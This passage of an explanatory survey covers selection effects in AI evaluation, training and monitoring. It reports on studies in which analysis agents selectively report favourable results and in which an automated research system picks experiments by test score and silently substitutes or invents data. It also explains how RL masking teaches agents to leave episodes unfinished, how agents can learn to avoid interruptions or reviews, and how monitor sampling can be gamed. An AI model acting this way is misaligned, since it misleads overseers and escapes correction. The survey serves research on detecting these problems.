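A harder requirement is that the agent's choice depend on the results about as strongly in a small subsample as in the full dataset. An effect large enough to sway the agent in 2,000 records may be invisible in 200, and more replays won't fix that. Subsamples can also contain whatever led the agent to choose q. Gunsilius and colleagues prove an upper limit on this distortion, which shrinks to zero as subsamples become a smaller part of the data. But when each subsample is a tenth of the data and the agent picks the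 analysis one time in ten, the limit is 34 percentage points. The evidence that the method works at realistic sizes therefore comes more from the simulations than from the theory.

The researchers call another assumption "trust your agent". The agent's code must match the agent's description of it, and the agent's copies must correctly judge whether two analyses match. But *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which presents a tool for charting the choices in agents' analyses, found measurable gaps between the agents' code and their written accounts. In the minimum-wage application, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check the matches.

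Finally, the prompt must not depend on the data. If a researcher reads the first answer and asks the agent to look again, a replay cannot reproduce that human choice.

### How much the prompt matters

Studies from 2026 disagree about how easily a prompt can steer an agent's conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, including METR's trial of AI tools for programmers. The prompts ranged from a sceptical one, which called the hypothesis implausible, to an aggressive one, which openly encouraged the agent to search for a significant result. A second AI system audited all 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those under the aggressive prompt and 21% of those under the sceptical one. The audit caught a good deal of the bad practice, but among the runs that passed, the share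 supporting the hypothesis was still 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the aggressive prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone would change which results an agent reported. They told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold a view, for instance that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite views got almost the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

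This was a stronger claim than earlier work had supported. According to Miao and colleagues, previous studies, including Asher and colleagues' February working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, had found that explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates but that slanted wording alone had modest effects. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's Codex, describes a much larger effect in another study. A prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent's statistical analysis didn't change, but it left out the rule it was supposed to use for reaching a verdict.

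The effect of assigned beliefs seems to depend on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting significant effects in the expected direction. No agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But GPT-6-Luna also found a significant effect in 98% of the trials where there was no real effect. Newer models may ignore an assigned opinion and still respond strongly to a request for a striking result.

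How selectively a model reports also depends on the task, as Sonnet 5.5's results show. In the minimum-wage application, the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding about fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. When their original analysis looked favourable, the three GPT models were 1.7 to 2.0 times as likely to pick it as they were overall. Sonnet picked its original analysis in about 90% of replays whether or not it looked favourable, so its λ was 1.00 and its p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. In 97% of the replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. On the full dataset, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

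Sonnet may have shown restraint because it recognised the data, since it named the original study in 19% of its replays. But λ was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the variables, places and dates, although Sonnet still named the study in 11% of those replays. In the simulated trials, where there was no familiar study or obvious main outcome, Sonnet reported a significant finding 74% of the time. Its restraint on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

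Miao and colleagues propose a check on selective reporting called the *m-value*. Many agents with different views analyse the same data, and the m-value measures how extreme the reported result is among all the analyses they tried. In the study of human research teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses were in the most extreme 5%.

The m-value and λ can lead to different conclusions. Luna tried 811 immigration analyses under three versions of the prompt, and about 12% were at least as negative as the one it reported. Doubling that share, as the method requires, gives an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but λ shows that Luna was more than twice as likely to pick the analysis when it looked good. An m-value can reveal that few other analyses support a result, but not whether the agent would have reported something else if the data had come out differently. It also changes with the opinions that the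 researcher assigns to the comparison agents.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Systems that automate machine-learning research make similar choices at several points. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system would have seen before, in which a model must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

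The first test was whether the systems choose easy benchmarks. Each system could pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and appeared in random order. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when those scores were left out. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. This is a careless way to choose, but it doesn't favour high scores when the order is random.

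Both systems selected experiments by their test scores. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set that they use once at the end, because the best of several test scores tends to be too high. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and found five experiments in each that ranked in the same order on all three sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. For each project, the system's selection step chose among the five experiments ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones, for a total of 200 trials under each condition.

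| Experiment the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

A selection step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. The 200 trials come from only 20 projects, so they are less informative than 200 independent trials, but the shift is large for both systems. The experiment doesn't show how much the practice inflates published scores, and both systems used models that are now well out of date. The software's design is partly responsible for the problem, because the selection step could not favour high test scores if the software hid them.

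The systems also sometimes replaced the data without disclosing it in the paper. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist datasets with deliberately wrong labels, which limited the accuracy expected from an honest method to about 70% or 80%. In four of 20 runs, the system reported accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had often used a small part of the data or made up a new dataset.

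### What reviewers can detect

Reading the final report is a weak defence against selective reporting, because the reported analysis may be reasonable. Miao and colleagues gave summaries of their agents' analyses to reviewers, who looked for serious methodological errors. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses, and a majority of the human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. Analyses on either side of each question passed at about the same rate.

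Luo and colleagues tested whether more information would help an AI reviewer detect projects that had selected results by test score. With only the paper, the reviewer detected 32% of these projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. With the logs and code as well, it detected 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. They recommend that journals require both logs and code. Logs list the experiments that the agent ran and left out of the paper, but finding out which analysis it would have chosen if the results had been different requires running the agent again.

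## What does training teach an agent whose behaviour decides which episodes count?

A selection effect in an evaluation misleads the people who read the score. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the agent. The agent attempts each task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the agent's behaviour also affects which attempts receive a reward or enter the update, training can teach it to get attempts into the scored set or keep them out.

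The controller that handed over to a human at all 6,771 decisions is an extreme case, since only episodes that ended on their own could earn anything. A milder version arises whenever training limits length, time or steps, because developers must decide how to treat attempts that hit the limit. They can count these as failures, leave them out of the update (called masking or filtering), or grade whatever the agent has produced so far. Researchers disagree about which is best.

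### Two ways to raise the average reward

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, give a simple formula for what happens when cut-off attempts count as failures. They trained models to solve mathematics and coding problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Let |y| be the length of a response, T the limit, and r the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns 0, so only finished responses contribute to the average:

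E[r] = P(|y| ≤ T) × E[r given |y| ≤ T].

The average reward is the probability of finishing times the average reward among finished attempts. Training can therefore raise it by making the agent finish more often or by making its finished work better.

Suppose the software company's coding agent finishes 90% of its episodes and 60% of the finished patches work. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Another version finishes 50% of its episodes and 80% of those patches work, for an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Training that counts only finished episodes will favour the second version, which looks better because it leaves more of its failures unfinished. Out of 100 episodes, it produces 14 fewer working patches and 26 fewer broken ones.

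The success rate among finished episodes can rise even when the agent hasn't improved. For example, if it starts running out of time on most hard tickets, the episodes it finishes will mostly be easy ones.

### The Skywork experiment

He and colleagues saw both factors when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At first, about 40% of responses hit the limit and counted as failures. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses hit the limit. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same period and only later began to recover. Part of that fall may have occurred because the model was finishing more of the harder problems, which need longer answers.

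The researchers worried that training was teaching the model to be brief rather than to reason, so they compared three ways of treating cut-off responses, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

All three used a version of GRPO, a common training method in which the model attempts each problem several times, 16 in this experiment. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for the group of attempts at that problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, for a smaller group with three correct answers, two wrong answers and three cut-off responses.

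| Treatment of cut-off responses | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each cut-off response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Include them in the average, then leave them out of the update | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Leave them out of both | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the last row, the advantages of the five finished attempts add up to zero. The update favours correct answers over wrong ones but doesn't favour finishing, and a cut-off response is the only kind of failure with no penalty. In the middle row, the five advantages add up to 1.125, so finished attempts become more likely as a group even though the cut-off ones don't enter the update.

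When He and colleagues left cut-off responses out of both the average and the update, accuracy among finished responses rose, as they had intended. But overall training accuracy fell, and the share of cut-off responses kept growing. They wrote that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking", meaning that the model raised the quantity it was trained on without getting better at the task. Leaving cut-off responses out of only the update gave results between the other two.

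They then tested all three models on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, at which few responses are cut off. The three were equally accurate. The higher accuracy among finished responses therefore did not mean the model was better at mathematics when it had room to finish. He and colleagues suggest that the model may also have failed to improve because the growing number of masked responses left less data for each update.

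Counting cut-off responses as failures also usefully shortened responses. In the first training stage of their released mathematics model, the average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy at the 32,000-token limit stayed about the same. When they later raised the training limit, both length and accuracy increased again, so the early pressure to be brief did no lasting harm. They used no masking in their final models.

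### What each kind of masking optimises

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out the objective that corresponds to each kind of masking in PPO, an older training method. PPO trains an *actor*, the model that attempts the tasks, and a *critic*, a network that predicts the actor's reward. An attempt's advantage is its actual reward minus the critic's prediction, so the prediction plays the same role as the group average in GRPO.

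Let P be the probability of finishing a given task and q the average reward among finished attempts. Write ∇ for the direction in which a small change to the actor raises a quantity fastest. If cut-off attempts earn nothing and the critic is accurate, the average update points in one of these directions:

- Masking for both actor and critic: ∇q
- Masking for the actor only: ∇q + (1 − P) q ∇log P
- No masking: ∇q + q ∇log P

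The last line follows from the factorisation, since the gradient of P × q is P∇q + q∇P, and dividing by P gives the expression shown. The first line has no term for finishing. A critic that learns only from finished attempts predicts q, so the actor gets credit only for beating its average among finished attempts. Zhou and colleagues prove that this update maximises reward conditional on finishing.

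With actor-only masking, the critic still learns from cut-off attempts and predicts the lower value P × q. Finished attempts beat this prediction on average, which restores some incentive to finish. The incentive is weak when most attempts finish: at P = 0.9 it is a tenth as strong as it would be without masking, and at P = 0.5 it is half as strong. The actor may therefore drift towards longer attempts for some time before anything counteracts the drift.

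The same reasoning applies to the table for GRPO. Leaving cut-off responses out of both steps corresponds to masking for both networks, and leaving them out of the update alone corresponds to actor-only masking. This would explain why leaving them out of the update alone gave intermediate results in the Skywork experiment.

Zhou and colleagues tested the three variants on open-ended programming problems with a 9-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens. With masking for both networks, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of cut-off attempts approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Actor-only masking did best, though it still had a burst of cut-off attempts and a drop in reward around step 160. On mathematics problems, masking for both networks again led to more cut-off attempts and lower scores. Actor-only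 masking at first matched training without masking, then collapsed.

The formulas treat a whole response as a single action, and Zhou and colleagues note that the result for masking both networks may not hold exactly when the critic makes a prediction at every token. The prediction about cut-off attempts still held on both kinds of task. To address the separate problem of stability, they made two further changes to how the critic learns. On the programming problems, none of the three runs of the full method collapsed, while two of the three runs with actor-only masking alone did.

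That last result also shows that a single training run can establish little, since someone who tried actor-only masking once could have reported either success or collapse.

### Why developers disagree about masking

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues for masking cut-off responses (leaving them out of the update) because the usual reward of −1 can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. But the final recipe also discourages long responses, with a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, so DAPO is not evidence that a model trains best with no pressure to finish.

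Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended masking to a coding agent. It left out every run that reached the limit on context length, steps or time (20 minutes), for nearly the opposite reason. An agent may stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and go on to edit unrelated files. Rewarding the whole run would also reward the aimless editing. Counting only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a training run with masking, the agent also wrote less at each step but took more steps.

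Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, tried the same method on another coding agent and got the opposite result, with the reward falling steadily until training collapsed. Treating cut-off runs as failures without masking them had also led to collapse. About a fifth of runs were hitting a limit early in training, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting its patch. The researchers checked the patches these runs left and found that 24.3% solved the problem, so nearly 5% of all runs had succeeded but received a reward of zero.

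Their solution was to submit the patch automatically when a run hit a limit, and to give it half the normal reward if it worked. An agent with a working patch still earns more by submitting it itself, but no longer loses the whole reward if it hits a limit first. The agent also saw how many steps it had left. With these rules the reward grew steadily, and reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%. Even so, the agent's runs most often took between 120 and 140 steps out of a maximum of 150.

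Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement with DeepSWE to the starting point. Their agent had already learned from many long examples and trained on more varied problems, while DeepSWE's agent began without such examples and trained on simpler problems. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by swapping the models or the data. They describe DeepSWE's method as giving cut-off runs a reward of zero and then masking them, which suggests these runs still count in the group average. If so, the method still gives the agent some incentive to finish, but a weak one when only a fifth of runs are cut off.

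The effect of masking also depends on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without masking at four successive limits. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially cut off. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it hurt performance, and the model trained without it scored 1.2 points higher on each of two sets of AIME problems and 1.5 and 2.9 points higher on two sets of coding problems. That model still led when allowed 64,000 tokens at test time, although its lead on the mathematics problems shrank to less than a point.

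These differences are small. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a score on AIME 2024, so chance could produce a gap of 1.2 points between two models. But all four comparisons at the 32,000-token limit favoured training without masking, and the pattern makes sense. The 8,000-token limit was a temporary way to save computing time, and many of the responses it cut off would have been correct with more room. The 32,000-token training limit was the same as the main test limit, so a response that exceeded it would also fail in the test.

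The Skywork experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since masking didn't help there even at 8,000 tokens. The two teams started from different models, but it is unclear from the papers whether this explains the different results.

Masking can also fail by removing too much data. A chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, describes a run that stalled after Verma switched on a recommended setting for masking cut-off responses. Many good responses were long and regularly hit the length limit, so the setting removed most of each batch. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and the few attempts that remained often had the same reward, so the model stopped learning. The training loss didn't show why. Verma advises raising the limit instead of masking. The chapter doesn't report how many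 responses were lost, and its explanation doesn't involve a growing share of cut-off responses, so this case adds little support to the EasyPPO analysis.

Two other teams chose rules other than masking every cut-off response or none. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained small coding models. They masked a cut-off response with a fixed probability, and only if it hadn't given a wrong answer and wasn't repeating itself. Training was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than when they masked every cut-off response or none. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then declined. Higher masking rates also made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit, as expected if masking weakens the incentive to finish.

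*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, instead gives a response cut off mid-generation a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for an honest failed attempt. Such a response contains no evidence about whether the model can fix the bug, according to the report, but a score of 0 would penalise it no more than trying and failing. The rule gives the agent a strong reason to finish, but it may also punish some sound work.

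These results come from different models, tasks and limits, and many rest on one run per condition, so they don't support a general rule for or against masking. They suggest that a developer should track both the share of episodes that finish and the success rate among those episodes, because masking can make the success rate look good while the share that finish collapses. A developer who only wants to train on fewer episodes can choose them at random, which gives the agent no reason to avoid finishing.

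### Interruptions the agent learns to avoid

Work on switching agents off first raised the idea that a learning agent may come to influence when its episodes are cut short. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford introduced *safe interruptibility* in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They asked how a person could stop a learning agent from doing something harmful without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

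"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. When the robot goes out on rainy days, someone has to interrupt it and bring it back in. If carrying a box earns 1 point, sorting one earns 0.6, and it rains on half the trips, then going outside earns only 0.5 on average, because an interrupted trip earns nothing. The robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although its owner only meant to protect it from the rain.

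The same mechanism can teach an agent to seek interruptions. If the robot loses a point for every minute a job remains unfinished, and an interruption stops the losses, the robot can limit them by going out in the rain. In both cases, the robot only needs to learn which actions lead to higher rewards, and it doesn't need any concept of being switched off.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions. For example, a person forces a robot to follow another policy, such as "go back inside", and then returns control to it. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

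Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns from the next step. Q-learning and a related method called Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Once the robot is outside, its best action is to carry a box, worth 1 point. Q-learning uses the value of that best action, so with γ close to 1 it values going outside at about 1, even if someone then forces the robot back in. Sarsa uses the value of the action that happened, which on half the trips is the forced return, worth nothing. It therefore values going outside at about 0.5 and learns to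 sort boxes instead.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be fixed by making its update target use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the person forced on it. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring, so each interruption must have some chance of failing during training, although this chance can shrink towards zero. If the button always worked from the start, the robot might never learn what happens outside in the rain.

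The methods that train today's language models don't have this protection. GRPO and PPO learn from the rewards of episodes as they unfolded, including any interruption, so in this respect they are closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. Q-learning also loses its protection if the software records an interruption as the real end of an episode. With no next situation, the second part of the target disappears, and the agent learns that an interruption means no further reward.

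*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) demonstrates this last problem. In its method for improving an existing policy, an expert triggers an emergency stop when things go wrong. The researchers set the reward for these stops to zero, so that nothing explicitly discouraged them, but recorded each stop as the end of the episode. The policy still learned to avoid stops, because each one ended its chance to earn more reward. It drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to preserve, and its success rate collapsed. The paper therefore recommends that the learning algorithm treat a stop as a break in the recording, after which further reward was still possible. The same reasoning applies to limits that exist only to save computing time, like the one that distorted what the handover controller learned.

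### When actions determine whether the reward is visible

An episode can also finish without the learner observing the reward. Suppose the software company trains its coding agent on reviewers' verdicts, and the agent can choose whether to request a review. Each patch has some value to the company, reviewed or not, but the learner observes that value only when a reviewer checks the patch.

Simone Parisi and colleagues formalised this situation in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. A monitored one adds a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees the reward the environment produces or a blank. At each step the agent takes an action in the environment, such as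 submitting a patch, and an action that affects the monitor, such as requesting a review. Monitoring can also use resources, such as a reviewer's time.

The agent's goal is to maximise the total real reward, including rewards it never sees, minus the penalties for monitoring. A blank therefore means the reward is unknown, not zero.

Scoring unreviewed episodes as zero can teach the agent either to seek reviews or to avoid them. Suppose a working patch is worth +1 and a broken one −1, and the agent's patches for hard tickets work 30% of the time. A reviewed patch for a hard ticket then earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an unreviewed one earns 0, so the agent learns to skip reviews on the tickets where it does badly.

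Now suppose a working patch is worth 1 and a broken one 0. Recording a blank as 0 then treats an unreviewed patch as a failure. If the agent could choose between a method that works 90% of the time but is never reviewed and one that works 40% of the time and is always reviewed, it would learn to prefer the worse method. The company has only changed the reward scale, which shouldn't affect which patch is better, but the change matters here because 0 is now the worst possible reward, whereas it was an ordinary value on the earlier scale.

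A learner that ignores the blanks and updates only when it sees a reward learns nothing from the tickets that went without a review, and its estimates depend on which ones it chose to have reviewed. A better approach is to learn a *reward model* from the visible rewards, predicting the reward for each action in each situation, and to use its predictions when the reward is hidden. This works under the same two conditions as weighting by the scoring probability: hidden rewards must be missing at random given what is on record, and every relevant action must have some chance of being observed (positivity).

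*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cases where positivity fails. The method seeks out situations in which it can observe rewards, and models both the environment and the monitor. If the agent can never observe some rewards, no algorithm can learn the best policy, because the same observations are consistent with different hidden rewards. The method instead aims for the *minimax-optimal* policy, which does best if every permanently hidden reward takes its worst possible value. An agent following this policy therefore has no reason to prefer work merely because its failures would go unobserved.

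Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method gets close to this policy within a limited number of steps. Earlier algorithms guaranteed success only in the long run. The method needs more steps when the agent observes the reward less often, so a monitor that works one time in a thousand can make learning very slow.

The guarantee applies to environments small enough for the algorithm to keep separate estimates for every situation and action. A coding agent almost never encounters the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from reviewed work to unreviewed work. Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied this problem in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025). With a learned reward model, their agents often did nearly as well as possible even where some rewards were never visible. But the agents sometimes generalised too far, assigned the wrong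 rewards to unmonitored situations, and behaved badly as a result. Making the agents more cautious where the reward model was uncertain reduced this problem but came with no formal guarantee.

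## Where does this arise in the monitoring of deployed systems?

Developers keep checking an agent after they release it because customers give it tasks that no benchmark contains. The developers can't read every episode, so monitoring software picks some for a person or a second model to examine. If the agent's behaviour affects which episodes the software picks, the failure rate in those episodes can be far from the rate across all episodes, and some kinds of failure may never be noticed.

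### How a monitor picks episodes

The software company could learn about its coding agent's failures in five ways:

| How an episode gets picked | What determines the choice | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw at the start | A random number, before the agent has done anything | Only by changing how many episodes there are |
| Selection after the end | Features of the finished record, such as errors or running time | By recovering from errors quietly or finishing sooner |
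| Alert | A rule or second model that flags a suspicious step | By taking steps that the rule doesn't cover |
| User report | A user who notices a problem and complains | By how convincing its final message is |
| Request for help | The agent, when it stops to ask | Completely |

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a manual page from an open-source project for recording what software does, calls the first two methods head sampling and tail sampling. Both apply to *traces*, which record a request as it moves through a system. An agent's trace can cover one episode. In head sampling, the software decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, usually from its ID and a target such as 5% of all traces. In tail sampling, it decides after seeing all or most of the trace, so it can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long.

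According to OpenTelemetry, large systems almost always need tail sampling, because head sampling alone can't guarantee that they keep every trace with an error. Keeping all of these traces helps engineers find faults, but it distorts the failure rate measured from the sample. Suppose the coding agent completes 10,000 episodes and fails in 1,000 of them. An error message appears in 400 of the failures, and in 500 successes where the agent hit an error and recovered. The other 600 failures contain no error message, for instance because the agent fixed the wrong bug. The company keeps every episode with an error message and a random 5% of the rest. Its reviewers find 430 failures in 1,355 episodes, a failure rate of 32%, when the true rate is 10%.

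Weighting each scored episode by the inverse of its scoring probability removes this bias and leaves only chance error, because the probabilities are known. Each episode from the random 5% counts twenty times, which brings the estimate back to 1,000 failures in 10,000 episodes.

The correction also works when the agent's behavior changes. If an update leads the agent to produce fewer error messages, so that only 200 of its 1,000 failures contain one, the unweighted rate falls from 32% to 21%. This would look to the company like a large improvement, even though the agent fails as often as before. The weighted estimate stays at about 10% but is less precise. If the company had kept only the episodes with error messages, it could not have used weighting to estimate the failure rate among the rest.

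A tail sampler has to store each trace until it decides whether to keep it, and OpenTelemetry warns that an overloaded sampler may need to fall back on a simpler method. An agent that produces very long traces could trigger this fallback without anyone noticing. The weights used to correct for sampling would then be wrong unless the software logs the probability it actually used.

Requests for help are the least representative source of episodes to review. Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks, so a company that reviewed only the episodes where it asked would see a disproportionate share of complex tasks. The company would also miss every episode where the agent should have asked but didn't.

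### Long episodes fill the sample

Some monitors sample individual steps instead of whole episodes. If half of the agent's episodes have 10 steps and half have 90, a monitor that picks steps at random will pick from a long episode 90% of the time and can easily miss failures in short ones.

If the agent fails in 40% of short episodes and 10% of long ones, its true failure rate is 25%. Among the episodes the monitor lands in, the rate is

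0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

If L is the length of an episode and Y is whether it fails, the error is Cov(L, Y) / E[L]. This is the covariance formula for missing scores with L in place of R, because an episode's chance of being picked is proportional to its length. In the example, the covariance is −6 and the average length is 50, which gives the 12-point error.

To correct the estimate, the company weights each sampled episode by 1/L, where L is the episode's final length. The 90% of picks that come from long episodes then carry the same total weight as the 10% from short ones, and the estimate returns to 25%. The company can't compute an episode's weight until the episode ends.

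The right weight depends on how the monitor works. Suppose it examines each step with a probability of 1%, and the company counts an episode once no matter how many of its steps are examined. A 10-step episode then has a 9.6% chance of inclusion and a 90-step episode 60%, so the long episode is about six times as likely to be included. Weighting by 1/L would be correct for a ratio of nine, so here it would overcorrect and give a failure rate of 28%. If the company instead wants the share of *steps* that are harmful, a random sample of steps needs no weights.

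Sampling by step will make an agent look better if it gives up quickly when it is failing, and worse if it keeps trying. In the MAESTRO records, failed runs were typically much longer than successful ones, so sampling by token would probably overstate the failure rate.

A randomly sampled step can come from a long episode and still miss what went wrong in it. If only one step in 90 reveals the problem, a random step from that episode has a 1.1% chance of being the right one. Some failures are visible only across several steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole trajectories (complete sequences of an agent's actions) after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. Drawing whole episodes at random also removes the length effect, but reading them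 takes more work.

### Crashes just after Autopilot gave up control

Whether a driver-assistance system's failure is counted can depend on when the system stops. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means that it steers the car and controls its speed but the driver must stay attentive. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a report by the US road safety agency NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

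A rule that counted only crashes with the system active at impact would miss crashes in which it handed over control less than a second before. The driver would officially have been in control but would have had too little time to do much. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

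In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order avoids this problem by requiring named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This window was already in the first order in June 2021, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), so it was not a response to the Autopilot finding.

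Tesla uses a shorter window for its own statistics. In its impact report for 2020, Tesla wrote that it counts any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within the previous five seconds. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, describes the same window in the company's figures for its Full Self-Driving system. Tesla says it uses this window because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over.

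None of this shows that Autopilot gave up control to avoid having crashes counted. The 2022 report gives the timing but no motive. A system that hands over control when it can't handle a situation will often do so just before a crash, whatever the reporting rules are. A crash one second after the handover would also still be counted under both the five-second and the 30-second rules. The selection effect would come from combining ordinary behavior with a badly chosen rule, as it does when test software drops every episode that ends in a question.

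### How long should the window be?

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) contains evidence on the choice between a five-second and a 30-second rule. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the speed control stayed on, and the car then drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A rule that required the steering to be active at impact would miss all 55 crashes, and a five-second rule could miss up to 12.

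A longer window also brings in crashes that the system had little to do with. Of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use, NHTSA set aside 81 because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged, and 165 more because another vehicle was at fault. Including irrelevant crashes is less serious than missing relevant ones, because an investigator can discard an irrelevant report after reading it but can't examine a crash that nobody reported.

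NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) left the window unchanged. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April. Its definition of "engaged" includes attempts to switch the system on that the car rejected or aborted. For Level 2 systems, companies must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Stricter rules, which also cover towed vehicles and some property damage, apply to more automated systems that can do all of the driving under at least some conditions. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and the rest monthly.

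In a letter to the agency in May 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car makers' US trade association, recommended shortening the window to five seconds, which would match a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. It also asked the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order, arguing that the number of covered vehicles is growing quickly and that companies must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies.

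NHTSA rejected both changes later that month. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking approval to collect the reports for another three years, it argued that 30 seconds allows for the handover between car and driver and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether they or the car is in control. A different window would also make new figures hard to compare with old ones. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation and will keep considering the length of the window as it does so.

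### What crash reports still miss

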